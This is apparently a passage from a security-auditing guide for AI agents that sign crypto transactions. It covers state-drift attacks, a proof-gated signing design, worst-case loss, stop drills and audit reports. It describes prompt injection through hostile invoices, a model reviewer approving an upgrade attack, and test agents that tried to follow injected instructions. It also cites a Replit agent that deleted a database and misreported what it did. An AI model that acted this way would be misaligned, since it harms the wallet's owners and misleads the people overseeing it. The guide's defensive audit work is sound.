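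A token can also change its behaviour on a timer. Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, tested 2,121 tokens that organisers had promoted on Telegram. In 191 cases, a simulated purchase and immediate sale succeeded, but the sale failed if the researchers waited up to ten seconds. USDC has no transfer fee or such timer, so this risk matters mainly for agents that trade unfamiliar tokens.

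### Correct approvals that still allow a loss

All three cases can get past a list of permitted contracts, a simulation and a language model that reviews transactions, even if each one works as designed. The list confirms that the transaction calls the right address, but does not check the price, code or fee that will apply when it executes. The simulation gives an accurate result for an earlier state. The reviewing model can confirm that the request matches the task and that the simulated result looks fair, but it has no information about the later state either.

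Running all three checks wouldn't solve the problem, because they all finish before the transaction executes. Another option is to check the result during execution and cancel the transaction if the result is bad. Ethereum makes this possible because a transaction either completes or reverts. If it reverts, the network undoes all its changes and charges only the fee.

### Proof-Gated Signing, step by step

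Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, proposes a system that does this. The paper is a September 2026 preprint by one independent researcher. The design needs a smart-contract wallet and a guard, which is a program that sits between the agent and the signing key. The agent can't sign anything itself. For each proposed transaction, the guard and the wallet do the following:

1. **Simulate.** The guard executes the transaction on a copy of the current state.
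2. **Extract the effects.** It records how each tracked asset's balance changed, what allowances remain, who owns the contracts that belong to the wallet, and what each approved payee received. It refuses the transaction if, for instance, money went to an unapproved personal account or an untrusted contract kept an allowance.
3. **Check the value policy.** The policy limits how much value the wallet may lose. Prices are uncertain, so the guard tests a band from 0.5% below to 0.5% above each asset's stated price. A solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, looks for any prices in the band that would break the policy.
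4. **Derive conditions.** No asset may fall by more than it did in the simulation, and incoming assets must reach at least 99% of their simulated amounts. Payees must receive what the guard credited, allowances can't exceed their simulated levels, and contracts must keep their owners. The solver confirms that any balance changes within these conditions satisfy the value policy. If it can't, the guard tries again without the 1% tolerance, and refuses the transaction if that also fails.
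5. **Execute and check.** The guard signs a call that contains both the transaction and the conditions. The wallet records the balances, runs the transaction, compares the results with the conditions, and reverts everything if any condition fails.

The fifth step happens inside a single transaction, so nobody can change the state between the execution and the check. Ghosh acknowledges that this policy doesn't strictly need a solver, since the worst case is always at the edge of the price band and simpler code could calculate it. He prefers a solver because it also handles more complicated policies and gives a specific example of what went wrong.

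### The loss inequality

The value policy has two parts, a limit on each transaction and a budget for the session:

```
L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ
V = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ)pₐ

L ≤ sV + f
W_spent + L ≤ W_max
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | One tracked asset, such as USDC; each Σ adds up all of them |
| Δₐ | Change in the wallet's balance of that asset, negative if it falls |
| pₐ | The asset's price in dollars, anywhere in the band |
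| πₐ | Amount of the asset credited as a payment to an approved payee |
| L | Unexplained loss: value that left the wallet and neither came back as another asset nor reached an approved payee |
| V | Value that left the wallet, apart from payments |
| s | Permitted loss as a share of V, 3% in the tests |
| f | A small fixed allowance for loss, $25 in the tests |
| W_spent | Unexplained loss so far in the session |
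| W_max | Session budget, $5,000 in the tests |

For the invoice agent's swap, USDC falls by 5,000 and ETH rises by 1.990. At the stated prices, L is 5,000 − (1.990 × 2,500), or $25. The limit is $175 (3% of $5,000, plus $25), so the swap passes.

The guard also has to consider the worst prices in the band (USDC at $1.005 and ETH at $2,487.50) and the smallest amount of ETH its conditions would accept, 1.970 (99% of 1.990). L is then about $124 and the limit is about $176, so the guard can sign. If the sandwich attack then cut the output to 1.645 ETH, the wallet would revert the swap.

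A payment of 3,200 USDC to an approved supplier has an L of zero, because the payment term cancels the fall in the balance. The formula therefore wouldn't detect an overcharge within the guard's separate cap for that payee.

### Results of the scripted tests

Ghosh wrote 260 test scenarios, 140 harmful and 120 harmless. The harmful ones cover 14 kinds of attack with ten variants each. An attack counted as harmful if, with no defence, it sent more than $1 to the attacker, destroyed more than $1, or transferred ownership of the wallet's vault contract. This definition doesn't depend on the guard's own policy, so a harmful attack that the policy allows still counts against the guard.

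| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Total attacker gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| Static list | 100 (71.4%) | 100 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Simulation and value policy only | 81 (57.9%) | 117 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| Full system without payee checks | 121 (86.4%) | 117 (97.5%) | $80,000 |
| Full system | 131 (93.6%) | 117 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

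The static list covered contracts, functions, recipients and allowances. It did better than simulation partly because most of the attacks used unknown contracts, which the list blocks automatically. It also blocked 20 harmless transactions.

Fifty of the harmful scenarios involved state drift. Simulation missed all of them. The static list missed 40 and caught the other ten, which were upgrade attacks, only because the upgraded exchange wasn't on the list. With the full system, the attacker gained nothing in any of the 50. The wallet reverted 40 of the transactions. In the other ten, an attacker who could read the conditions tried to move the price as far as the conditions allowed, but exchange fees made this unprofitable. Without the guard, the same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 each time. Ghosh notes that the attacker's failure to profit depends on the pool's depth, the size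 of the trades and the tolerance. With a 1% tolerance, an informed attacker can generally take up to about 1% of the incoming amount.

In ten scenarios, a token's owner raised its fee just before a payment. The wallet sent exactly the intended amount, so its own balance looked right, but the payee received only 10% to 70% of the money. All ten attacks succeeded without the payee check. Other systems with similar features may lack this check. The Stacks blockchain, for example, lets users attach conditions to a transaction, but according to Stacks' *Post-conditions*, they verify only what an account sends. An auditor should ask exactly which balances a wallet's conditions cover.

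The checks added a median of about 41,000 gas, or 46%. With ETH at $2,500, that costs between $0.10 and $3.08 at the gas prices Ghosh considers. This is negligible for a $5,000 swap, but it could matter for an agent that makes many tiny payments.

### A language model as the reviewer

Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, review half the scenarios. The model received the task and the decoded transaction, and in a second version it also received the simulation's result. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks in both versions, compared with 93.3% for the full system on the same scenarios.

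With the simulation, the model refused all five swaps on a fake exchange, up from one. But it also approved the upgrade attack five times out of five, up from two, because the simulation ran before the upgrade and showed no problem. Ghosh considers this the study's central finding about overseeing agents. This finding rests on three changed decisions by one model, so it is better evidence that the effect can happen than of how common it is.

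The reviewer was also useful without the simulation. It refused all five sandwich scenarios because the swap had a minimum output of zero, which invited the attack. Proof-Gated Signing gives no such warning and reacts only to the result. The reviewer also refused all five harmless swaps with the same setting. A company might still want those refusals, since someone could easily add a minimum and resubmit the swap.

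In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku each operated the wallet as an agent on ten tasks, six of which contained injected instructions. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange. Both proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (bridges move tokens between blockchains), and the guard refused both deposits. Haiku reported trying to follow two other injections, but a safety filter in the software running the agent stopped those attempts before they reached the guard.

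These episodes are weak evidence for the guard. It was tested only against the fake-bridge attack, none of the injected tasks involved state drift, and the models had information showing that they were in a test environment. The guard would also have rejected a deposit to a genuine bridge, because such a deposit looks the same as a loss until the tokens arrive on the other blockchain.

### How far the results reach

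Ghosh designed both the defence and the attacks, so the 93.6% isn't an estimate of how the system would perform against real attackers. The result is also closer to 14 observations than 140, because the system prevented all ten variants of 13 kinds of attack and only one variant of the remaining kind. Repeating the tests with the same code gave identical results, which shows only that the tests are consistent. The paper reports that an independent audit of an earlier draft found a flaw in how the guard credited payments. Ghosh fixed it and added the fee attack on payments to the tests.

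The nine attacks that got through were slow drains. The agent made 20 to 30 swaps on a dishonest exchange, each losing about 1.8%, below the 3% limit. The session budget stopped them after losses of $4,530 to $4,760. The budget resets each session, so an attacker who can continue into a new session can take more.

A tight budget also blocks harmless transactions, because ordinary trading costs count towards it. Across five sessions with 200 harmless transactions in total, the guard blocked 17. Four were impossible withdrawals, which it correctly blocked, but nine exceeded the budget and four were large swaps. When prices in the test pools could drift from the guard's stated prices, it blocked 45.

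The system doesn't cover some losses. The wallet checks its conditions only during its own transactions, so they don't apply to permits or to money that a contract takes separately through an existing allowance. The wallet also can't check an asset that the guard doesn't track, such as an NFT. The guarantee depends on accurate prices, a sensible policy, and nobody else having access to the key.

It's also unclear how much protection a typical agent needs, because Ghosh didn't measure how often state drift affects real transactions, and the counts of sandwich attacks cover only one form of it. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025), a draft proposal for Ethereum, could make checks on results easier to build. It would let a contract inspect all the changes a transaction has made, including those to balances, code and stored data, and reject the result. That might catch changes to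 assets that nobody thought to list.

### State-drift tests for any agent

An auditor can test for state drift whether or not the agent uses Proof-Gated Signing. The auditor runs the whole system against a private copy of the blockchain, lets it check and sign a transaction, and then makes one change before executing the transaction.

| Change after signing | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| None | The transaction executes |
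| Another account trades first and moves the price | The swap reverts or loses no more than the stated tolerance |
| New code at the exchange takes the tokens and pays nothing | The transaction reverts |
| A test token's fee rises from 0% to 50% before a payment | The payment reverts because the payee would receive too little |
| A day passes before a swap executes | The swap reverts because its deadline has passed |

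The auditor determines the results from the balances of the wallet, the payee and the attacker. The company's preview can't be used as evidence because it shows the state before the change.

The auditor then repeats the price test with full knowledge of the agent's limits, to find the most an attacker can take without causing a revert. A series of swaps that each lose slightly less than the limit shows whether anything stops small losses from adding up, and restarting the agent halfway through shows whether the running total of losses persists.

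The auditor should also check what the agent does after a swap reverts. If it tries again with a lower minimum output, an attacker can keep blocking its swaps until the minimum is low enough to exploit. Code outside the model should set a limit below which the agent cannot lower the minimum. It should also limit the number of attempts, because each failure costs a network fee.

If a language model reviews transactions, the auditor gives it the same upgrade attack several times, with and without a clean simulation result, and compares how often the model approves the attack in each case. The model's input should also include when the simulation ran and whether anyone can change the contract's code. Whether this information would prevent the mistake in Ghosh's test is unknown, so the auditor has to measure its effect.

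If an agent buys unfamiliar tokens, the auditor can check them with HoneyCheck, a tool from Cernera and colleagues that simulates buying a token, granting the allowance needed to sell it, waiting and then selling. It compares the amounts received with those the exchange's formula predicts. The auditor should run the simulation from the agent's own address, because some tokens let only chosen addresses sell, and should repeat it with waits longer than ten seconds. HoneyCheck raised no false alarms on 967 tokens that the researchers assumed were legitimate, and flagged 90.2% of 1,859 tokens that other researchers had labelled as traps. Passing the test doesn't rule out later changes by the token's owner.

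### Testing the invoice agent's swap

The invoice agent requests a swap of 5,000 USDC. The policy engine approves the swap, and the signing service signs the transaction. The auditor decodes the transaction and finds that the minimum output is zero. The connector's developer had chosen zero so that swaps wouldn't fail when prices moved.

On the test copy, the auditor buys ETH with 100,000 USDC, executes the company's swap, and then sells the ETH. The company receives 1.645 ETH, as in the earlier table, and loses about $862. The swap breaks none of the engine's rules, because they limit what the agent spends but not what it receives.

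The company can fix this by having the engine refuse any swap with a minimum output below 1.970 ETH, which is 99% of the expected amount. The engine should calculate the expected amount from an independent price source. If it used only a simulation, an attacker could move the price beforehand, and the engine would accept the bad price. With the new rule, the auditor's attack makes the swap revert, and the company keeps its 5,000 USDC. An attacker who reads the minimum could still cost the company up to about $50, though exchange fees of about $30 and network fees would take most or all of the profit.

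Next, the auditor replaces the exchange's code with a version that takes as much USDC as it can and returns no ETH. The minimum output doesn't prevent this, because the exchange's original code was supposed to enforce it. The unlimited allowance lets the new code take all 200,000 USDC during a swap that the engine recorded as $5,000.

A smart-contract wallet could stop this by requiring that its USDC balance fall by no more than 5,000 and its ETH balance rise by at least 1.970. It would also have to remove the standing allowance, since the new code could otherwise take the USDC outside a swap. The wallet could instead use a single batch that grants an allowance of 5,000 USDC, makes the swap and confirms that no allowance remains. The company's engine currently rejects all batches and allowances, so it would need an exception for this sequence only, and the auditor would have to test that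 exception like any other rule.

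## Calculating the largest possible loss and testing the emergency stop

Once the auditor has tested the invoice agent's controls, the company will want to know how much it could lose if one of them fails. The worst-case loss is the most money that can leave the wallet in a stated failure before someone stops the transfers. Zealynx's audits include a similar figure, the largest credible loss if the model, the connector or a human reviewer fails.

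### The calculation

For each failure, the auditor needs to know how much money the attacker could reach, which limit would still apply, how often that limit resets, and how long it would take someone to stop the agent.

```
Worst-case loss = the smaller of:
    funds within reach
    limit per window × number of windows before the stop
```

If no limit applies, the loss is everything within reach.

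*APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for web services, guarantees that spending in a single window can't exceed the budget if the policy check comes before settlement. An attack that continues into the next window gets a new budget. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, subtracts the budget already used when it defines how much damage a compromised agent can do. For a worst case, the auditor should assume that the agent has used none of its budget, because an attacker can wait until the full budget is available.

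### From Friday evening to Monday morning

If an attack on the invoice agent starts on Friday at 18:00 and nobody looks at the wallet until Monday at 09:00, the attacker has 63 hours.

| Failure | Funds within reach | Limit that still applies | Loss by Monday 09:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient check fails, calendar-day cap holds | $250,000 | $20,000, resets at midnight | $80,000 |
| Recipient check fails, rolling 24-hour cap holds | $250,000 | $20,000 in any 24 hours | $60,000 |
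| Thief has the signing credential | $250,000 | None | $250,000 |
| Attacker controls the exchange's contract | 200,000 USDC | None | $200,000 |

The company's cap applies per calendar day, and the 63 hours span four dates, so the attacker can take $20,000 four times. With a rolling cap, each payment counts against the limit for the next 24 hours. The attacker could take $20,000 at 18:00 on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, but would have to wait until 18:00 on Monday to take more, nine hours after the stop.

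Even after the company adds the missing recipient check, the auditor calculates how much could be lost if the check fails, since a clerk could add an attacker's address to the list of allowed recipients. The $80,000 figure also depends on the engine limiting network fees, which could otherwise use up the wallet's ETH.

A thief with the signing credential needs only two transactions, one for the USDC and one for the ETH. The exchange's contract can take the USDC in one transaction but not the ETH, because allowances apply only to tokens. If the company tops up the wallet automatically, both losses could be larger than the table shows.

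Even a working cap gives little protection if nobody checks the wallet. An attacker taking $20,000 a day could empty this wallet in 13 days, while OpenAI took 91 days to discover its research model's spending.

### The change that reduces each loss most

Each row below makes one change to the original system.

| Change | Recipient check fails | Credential stolen | Exchange compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
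| None | $80,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Rolling 24-hour cap | $60,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Someone halts signing within an hour | $20,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Engine refuses all payments over the weekend | $0 | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Smart-contract wallet enforces the caps | $80,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| Allowance of 5,000 USDC, which staff renew by hand | $80,000 | $250,000 | $5,000 |
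| Wallet holds only 20,000 USDC | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Refusing weekend payments reduces the first loss most. The attacker could wait until Monday morning, but staff would then be at work and could limit the loss to one day's cap by checking payments every afternoon. The best single change is to keep less money in the wallet for the stolen credential, and to reduce the allowance for the exchange.

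A smaller balance is the only change in the table that reduces all three losses. The company would have to keep the other $230,000 under a key that the agent's software can't use and have a person approve each top-up. If the agent could request top-ups itself, the reserve would count as money within reach.

### Limiting the number of changed payments

A cap on amounts can allow more wrong payments than its owner expects. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves one alternative recipient for each payment and allows at most one replacement. The payer then decides to replace the recipient of the 12-unit payment. Until that decision reaches the payment system, both the old and the alternative recipients can receive money.

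An amount cap on replacements has to be at least 12 units, or it would block the genuine change. A compromised agent could then send 12 units to the old recipient and 4 to each of the three alternatives that nobody chose, misdirecting 24 units in total. If the rule instead allows one replacement of any size, the agent can misdirect only 16 units. No rule can reduce this further without information about which replacement the payer chose, because the agent could always carry out a different approved version, such as replacing only the second recipient, which would misdirect 16 units.

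How much a limit on the number of replacements helps depends on the payments. In simulated batches of 16 to 64 payments, a quarter of them replaceable, it reduced total worst-case losses by 16% to 17% compared with the amount cap. In the study's original payment scenarios, it reduced them by only 2.7%. Still, the rule is simple to add. In addition to its caps, the invoice company could allow at most one payment a day to a supplier whose address has recently changed.

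### How long stops have taken

Recent thefts from other blockchain systems, none of them AI agents, suggest how quickly attackers can take money. Resolv, which issues a dollar-pegged token, kept an important key in a cloud key service, as the invoice company does. In March 2026 attackers changed the key's access policy so they could sign with it, according to index.vn. Resolv's contract didn't check whether the number of new tokens matched the deposit, according to the security firm Halborn.

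According to CertiK, another security firm, the attackers falsely issued 50 million tokens at 02:21 and another 30 million about two hours later. Resolv's monitoring flagged the first issuance within about an hour, so the second seems to have come after the alert, and a faster response might have prevented it. The team didn't pause the contracts until 05:16 and revoked the compromised credentials at 05:30. Live Bitcoin News reports that the attackers were still active at 05:15.

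An attacker took tokens worth about $292 million from Kelp DAO, another cryptocurrency project, on a Saturday in April. The theft took a single transaction, according to Galaxy. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that Kelp paused its contracts 46 minutes later and blocked two more attempts. The pause needed several people's signatures, and Rekt's *KelpDao* reports that the money was gone before enough of them had signed. The theft from Drift took 12 minutes, according to Halborn.

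A person can't respond quickly enough to stop a theft that takes one transaction. For the invoice agent, an emergency stop mainly helps when a cap forces the attacker to wait. Without a cap, the company has to rely on a small balance and a small allowance.

### What monitoring must record

To reconstruct an incident, the company needs a complete record of each proposed transaction, including those the engine refused.

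| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The emails, attachments, tool results and saved notes that the model read |
| Versions | The model, prompt, tools and policy settings in use |
| Proposed action | The request as it arrived from the router |
| Policy decision | The result, the rule that decided it and the day's total so far |
| Signed bytes | The whole transaction or message, and the credential that requested it |
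| Result | The transaction's hash, and the changes in balances and allowances |

A shared identifier connects these records. Agentic Wallet's *Security Architecture*, the documentation for one wallet product, describes a trace ID for each request and a field for the stage where the request failed. Without such an identifier, staff would have to match records by time during an emergency.

QuillAudits suggests also publishing part of the record on the blockchain, including hashes of the agent's inputs and the model's reasoning. The company would still need the originals, because a hash doesn't reveal what a record contained. The proposed entry has fields for the target and the "value", but these might not show the recipient and amount of a USDC payment.

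The agent's explanation of what happened can't replace these records, because it may be false or may repeat a false result from the connector. Wang and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a company's production database and then misreported what it had done. The explanation is still worth keeping, because it may help investigators find the email that started the attack.

Someone also has to receive an alert. The most useful alerts for the invoice agent would cover:

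- a signature with no matching policy decision, which suggests a stolen credential;
- a fall in the balance with no matching signature, which suggests misuse of an allowance;
- a payment to an address that the company has never paid.

A monitor that watches only transactions sent from the wallet would miss a theft through the exchange, so the monitor also has to watch the token contract's records. Alerts should go to a person's phone, not to the mailbox the agent reads.

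### Where the stop must act

Cancelling an agent's current task may not stop all of its actions. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested cancellation in six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In every framework, at least one test action took effect after the software had reported the cancellation. Five of the frameworks could also pause for human approval before an action. In all five, another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause, so a rejection would come too late to prevent it.

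Khan used small test programs without a language model, so these results show what can happen but not how often it happens. In more realistic customer-service tasks, models usually made changes one at a time, which avoids the problem with pauses. But an attacker's text could make a model request several actions together.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a successful stop are misleading. A cancellation message shows only that some software accepted the request. A closed program may have left a payment in a queue, and revoking one credential doesn't affect work that another system has already accepted. In their scripted tests, a delayed action still took effect after cancelling the task alone or blocking new permissions alone. It failed when the receiving system also blocked it.

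For the invoice agent, that block belongs in the signing service, because switching off the policy engine would stop the agent but not a thief who has the credential. QuillAudits also recommends putting the emergency pause where the wallet authorizes transactions, so that the pause works whatever the model outputs. With a smart-contract wallet, the owner can cancel the agent's permission on the blockchain, and the wallet's code then rejects any request that uses it.

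One person should be able to stop the agent alone, since waiting for a second can be costly. Restarting it should require two.

### What a stop cannot recall

Stopping the signer doesn't cancel transactions it has already signed. An ordinary Ethereum transaction has no expiry date, so it stays valid until another transaction from the same wallet uses its sequence number. If the transaction isn't yet in a block, the company can try to replace it by sending another with the same number and a higher fee.

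The Drift attackers obtained signatures in advance for transactions on the Solana blockchain. These transactions normally expire after about 90 seconds, but those that use a feature called durable nonces stay valid indefinitely. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, the attackers tricked two members of Drift's five-person security council into signing transactions that later handed over control of the platform.

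A stop doesn't cancel allowances either, so the exchange's contract could still take the company's USDC while the signing service was off. Setting the allowance to zero and moving the money somewhere safe each require a signature, so the company can do neither if the emergency stop blocks all signing. It therefore needs a separate recovery credential, which staff keep away from the agent's machines. Ideally, that credential can only cancel allowances, replace pending transactions and send money to one safe address.

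### The stop drill

The auditor runs the drill on a test copy of the system, with the company's real alerts and the staff who would respond to a real attack. Management knows the date, but the staff on duty don't. On Friday at 18:00, the auditor makes the agent pay a stranger in test tokens. The first time below is measured from that payment, and the others from its discovery.

| Step | The clock stops when | Time in the example |
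|---|---|---|
| Detect | A person confirms that the payment was unauthorized | 63 hours |
| Halt signing | The signing service refuses a new request from the agent's credential | 25 minutes |
| Revoke session keys and allowances | The test blockchain shows no allowance, and the wallet refuses any old session key | 40 minutes |
| Clear memory | A restarted agent no longer has a false note that the auditor planted | 3 hours |
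| Replace credentials | The new ones work and every old copy fails, including the one in the backups | 5 hours |

The company has no alerts, so nobody notices until Monday. Halting takes 25 minutes because only one administrator knows how to disable the credential. The company has no session keys, so the third step covers only the exchange's allowance.

If the company added an alert that cut detection to ten minutes, the whole response would take 35 minutes, and an attack at 18:00 would cost at most $20,000. Responding in five minutes wouldn't reduce that loss, because the attacker can use up a day's cap with four quick payments. An attack just before midnight could still take $40,000, because the calendar-day cap would reset during the response. A rolling cap would prevent the second $20,000 loss.

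The auditor should also have three payments waiting when the stop begins: one that the engine has approved, one that the signer has signed, and one that the connector has sent. The auditor should then record which of them executed. Zhu and Wang allow the result "indeterminate" as well as "stopped" and "not stopped", and they don't count a timeout as success. For example, if the signing service keeps no list of its signatures, nobody can rule out that one is still outstanding.

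Some services may keep accepting a revoked credential because the revocation hasn't reached them. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) discusses credentials that expire after about five minutes, so that a revoked agent loses access at its next renewal. The renewals add some delay to normal work.

Replacing a credential must not reset the daily total. Zheng and colleagues warn that signing a new credential can restore a spent allowance if the system counts spending separately for each credential. The auditor spends $15,000 in test tokens, has the company replace the credential, and then requests two payments of $5,000. The engine should accept only the first.

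### Recovery

After halting the signer, the company should first move its money to an address with a new key. It should then copy the logs and the agent's memory before clearing anything, because the memory may contain the attacker's text. QuillAudits also recommends replacing the model credentials if the router might be involved, reviewing every decision the agent made during the attack, and checking whether the agent passed instructions to other agents.

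The company also has to find out how the attacker got in, or the same route could allow a second theft.

Before restarting the agent, staff should check the blockchain to see whether any invoice listed as unpaid has already been paid. Khan found that LangGraph could repeat an action when it resumed a paused task, so the agent might pay a supplier twice. The company can begin with a low cap and have a person approve each payment for the first few days.

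### False alarms

For the invoice company, stopping the agent by mistake usually costs little. If a false alarm delayed the 3,200 USDC payment and the supplier charged a 1.5% late fee, the company would lose $48. Preventing one $80,000 theft would pay for more than 1,600 such alarms. The greater danger is that frequent false alarms will lead staff to ignore them or disable the emergency stop.

An attacker could also trigger the stop. If any suspicious email halted all payments, anyone who knew the company's email address could keep the company from paying its bills. The automatic stop should therefore respond to unauthorized signatures or unexplained changes in the balance, while a suspicious email should only delay payment of the invoice that came with it.

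A stop can be much more expensive for an agent that trades with borrowed money. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* explains that borrowers on blockchain lending platforms have to keep enough collateral as prices move. If the collateral falls below a threshold, other traders compete for a reward by liquidating the loan. An agent that can't sign can't add collateral or repay the loan, so a false alarm while prices are volatile could cost its owner a large part of the collateral. Such an agent needs a restricted mode that allows only repayments and extra collateral for existing loans. The auditor has to test that mode as well, since an attacker might trigger the stop to use whatever the mode still permits.

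## Writing and reading the audit report: stating what is covered and what is not

By the end of the tests, the auditor knows which of the invoice agent's controls worked, how much each failure could cost and how long the company took to stop a theft. Most people who later rely on the agent will know only what they read in the report. The report therefore needs a threat boundary, a statement of which attackers and failures the audit covered, which it ruled out by assumption and which it left out.

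### What the report should state

| Statement | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions examined | Compare them with what is running today |
| Attackers assumed, and what each one starts with | Check whether the attacker they fear is included |
| Components trusted without examination | Ask whether anyone else has examined them |
| What the controls prevent, what they only limit and what they don't cover | Find the gaps that need another control |
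| Tests run, with the numbers of trials and distinct attacks | Judge how much a clean result is worth |
| Worst-case loss for each failure | Decide how much money to put in the wallet |
| Unresolved findings | Decide whether to wait for fixes |
| Changes that end the report's validity | Know when to ask for new tests |

Deciding what a control prevents and what it only limits takes the most judgement. Ghosh does this well in a table for Proof-Gated Signing, his system for checking a transaction's results as it executes. He sorts outcomes into guaranteed, bounded and not covered, and gives a reason for each. For example, the amount an approved payee receives is guaranteed, losses from slow drains are bounded, and permits are not covered.

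The table also includes easily omitted gaps. For example, when a contract forwards ETH during a transaction, the system checks the recipient only in the simulation, so a change in the blockchain's state after the simulation could defeat the check.

The table would still need to show how much a deployed agent could lose over time. With Ghosh's budget of $5,000 per session, an agent that started ten sessions a day could lose $50,000 a day. The auditor should convert each limit into the amount the agent could lose before someone stops it.

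The independent auditor of Ghosh's draft also recomputed every reported number from the raw logs and found that the draft's main claim was wrong. The draft attributed every failure that occurred when simulation was used alone to state drift, but slow drains caused some of them. The invoice company could ask its auditor for the raw logs and have someone else recount the results.

### Versions and trust in published reports

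In their review of MetaMask's Delegation Framework, Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze identify the code by its commit, a fixed version in the project's history. They also give a hash for each of the two files they examined, so anyone can check whether a copy matches.

They also describe each party's powers and how far the system trusts it. Delegates, who act for a wallet's owner, receive significant trust, and the reviewers warn that delegates could abuse it. If the delegate is an AI agent, anyone who can manipulate the agent through an email could abuse that trust too. The report doesn't discuss this risk or estimate the loss, which would depend on the limits each owner sets. Its disclosure states that no third party should rely on the report. Third parties would include someone who uses a wallet built by another company on the framework.

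In February 2026 the security firm OpenZeppelin reviewed software for wallets that need several people's signatures. Its report lists one commit for the code it reviewed and another for the code after fixes. The report assumes that whoever runs the software stores the keys safely, which is reasonable for software that many customers will install in different ways. If auditors of the invoice agent made the same assumption, they would miss the signing credential in the nightly backups.

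OpenZeppelin treated the server that passes proposed transactions between the signers as untrusted. One of its two high-severity findings was that the software didn't check whether a transaction matched the server's description of it, so people could sign something other than what they had read. An auditor who listed the invoice agent's connector as trusted would have no reason to look for the same fault there.

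The code can also change between the review and the release. In June 2026 Halborn reviewed smart accounts with session keys for Dsrv Labs, which then supplied a later version. Halborn names that version, lists the main changes and says it has not reviewed or approved them. OpenZeppelin (2025) notes that the released version of Uniswap's new wallet contract includes two files that it did not review. An agent's prompt can also change after an audit, but if the company keeps it on a settings page with no version history, nobody can list the differences.

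Some exclusions that suit a smart contract audit would put an agent's most important controls out of scope. ChainSecurity's *Mento MentoCoreV3 Audit*, for example, excludes the choice of values for configurable parameters. The invoice agent's spending caps and supplier list are such values, so under the same exclusion an auditor could confirm that the daily cap works without mentioning that someone had set it to $20 million.

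The documentation for Agentic Wallet, the product mentioned earlier for its trace IDs, includes a threat model. Threats in scope include compromised agent logic and stolen API keys, while those out of scope include a compromised host, false data from a node service and flaws in other people's contracts. Publishing these exclusions is useful because few users would guess them. But the documentation says only that rate limits and restricted permissions reduce the impact of a stolen API key, without giving an amount. The sample rate limit is 120 requests a minute, and a thief with the invoice agent's signing credential would need only two requests. The documentation also recommends adding spending limits to every wallet, so readers can't assume that a new wallet has any.

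### Findings that are "addressed" but not fixed

Halborn's report for Dsrv Labs begins by saying that 100% of the findings have been addressed. Of the 19 findings, Dsrv Labs fixed 8, accepted the risk of 7 and acknowledged the other 4. Halborn gives the status of each finding, but someone who read only the first line could think all 19 were fixed.

Totals can also be wrong. The summary in Certora's *Security Assessment Final Report* (2025), a contract audit of an investment app called Mamo, gives a total of 11 fixed findings, but the rows above it add up to 14. Counting the individual findings is safer. In a report on an agent, the auditor should mark a finding as open if an attacker could still use it, even if the client has accepted the risk.

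### Published audits of agents that handle money

No public report appears to cover a deployed wallet agent from the text it reads to the transactions it signs. Dedaub's *Gizatech AVS* (2025) comes closest. Giza was building a platform on which language models make trading decisions for users. Two auditors spent 20 days each on the software that runs the models' tools, the on-chain registry of those tools, and the plugins that let the platform use customers' accounts. They did not examine the models. The report refers to a future "initial deployment", so the platform doesn't seem to have been live yet.

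The auditors found four critical problems:

- an outsider could start a task in any user's name;
- someone could name a tool in a way that gave it extra privileges on the machine;
- the platform could call any function from a user's account;
- a tool could create transactions for users who had never asked for it.

None of these depends on misleading a model, so the audit found important problems despite its limited scope. Giza acknowledged the problem with unrestricted functions and planned to add session keys, and the report lists the other three as open. Giza may have fixed them since, but on the day the report appeared, Giza could truthfully have called its platform "audited" with four critical problems unfixed.

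Mamo divides users' deposits between two lending services. Certora spent six days on the project in March 2025, and its scope lists five contract files. Halborn then assigned one engineer to the contracts for four days and returned in December for a one-day review, also limited to contracts. The backend that decides how to divide the deposits isn't on Certora's list. Certora's report mentions AI agents only where Moonwell, the client, explains that an agent may set up an account for a user and can't easily supply the user's signature. A reader can't tell from the report whether a language model controls the deposits or, if so, what text it reads.

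Mamo's user-facing *Audits* page describes the systems that handle deposits, withdrawals and growth as "independently verified to work as expected". The contract reviews partly support this claim for deposits and withdrawals. Growth also depends on the backend's decisions, which a contract review doesn't test.

Someone may have done a full audit without a public report, because firms often need the client's permission to publish. Trail of Bits, for example, publishes only the reports that its clients clear for release. Its *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) shows that an audit can cover an agent's inputs and tools. The auditors divided the browser assistant's environment into two trust zones, traced how tools such as page fetching and history search moved data between them, and designed attacks that used those paths. An audit of a wallet agent could begin the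 same way and continue to the signer.

### Severity when an attack works only sometimes

Auditors commonly rate a finding by combining the damage it could cause with its likelihood. For prompt injection, the rating depends heavily on whether likelihood means the chance that one malicious email works or the chance that a determined attacker eventually succeeds.

Suppose the auditor tests the invoice agent before the company adds a recipient check. The auditor writes 30 hostile invoices with different wordings and sends each ten times. Three of the 300 emails, all with the same wording, cause a payment to the auditor's address, a success rate of 1%.

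That wording worked three times out of ten, but the auditor noticed it only because it had worked, so the rate may be partly luck. The auditor sends another 100 emails with the same wording, and 25 succeed. The true rate is probably between 18% and 34%.

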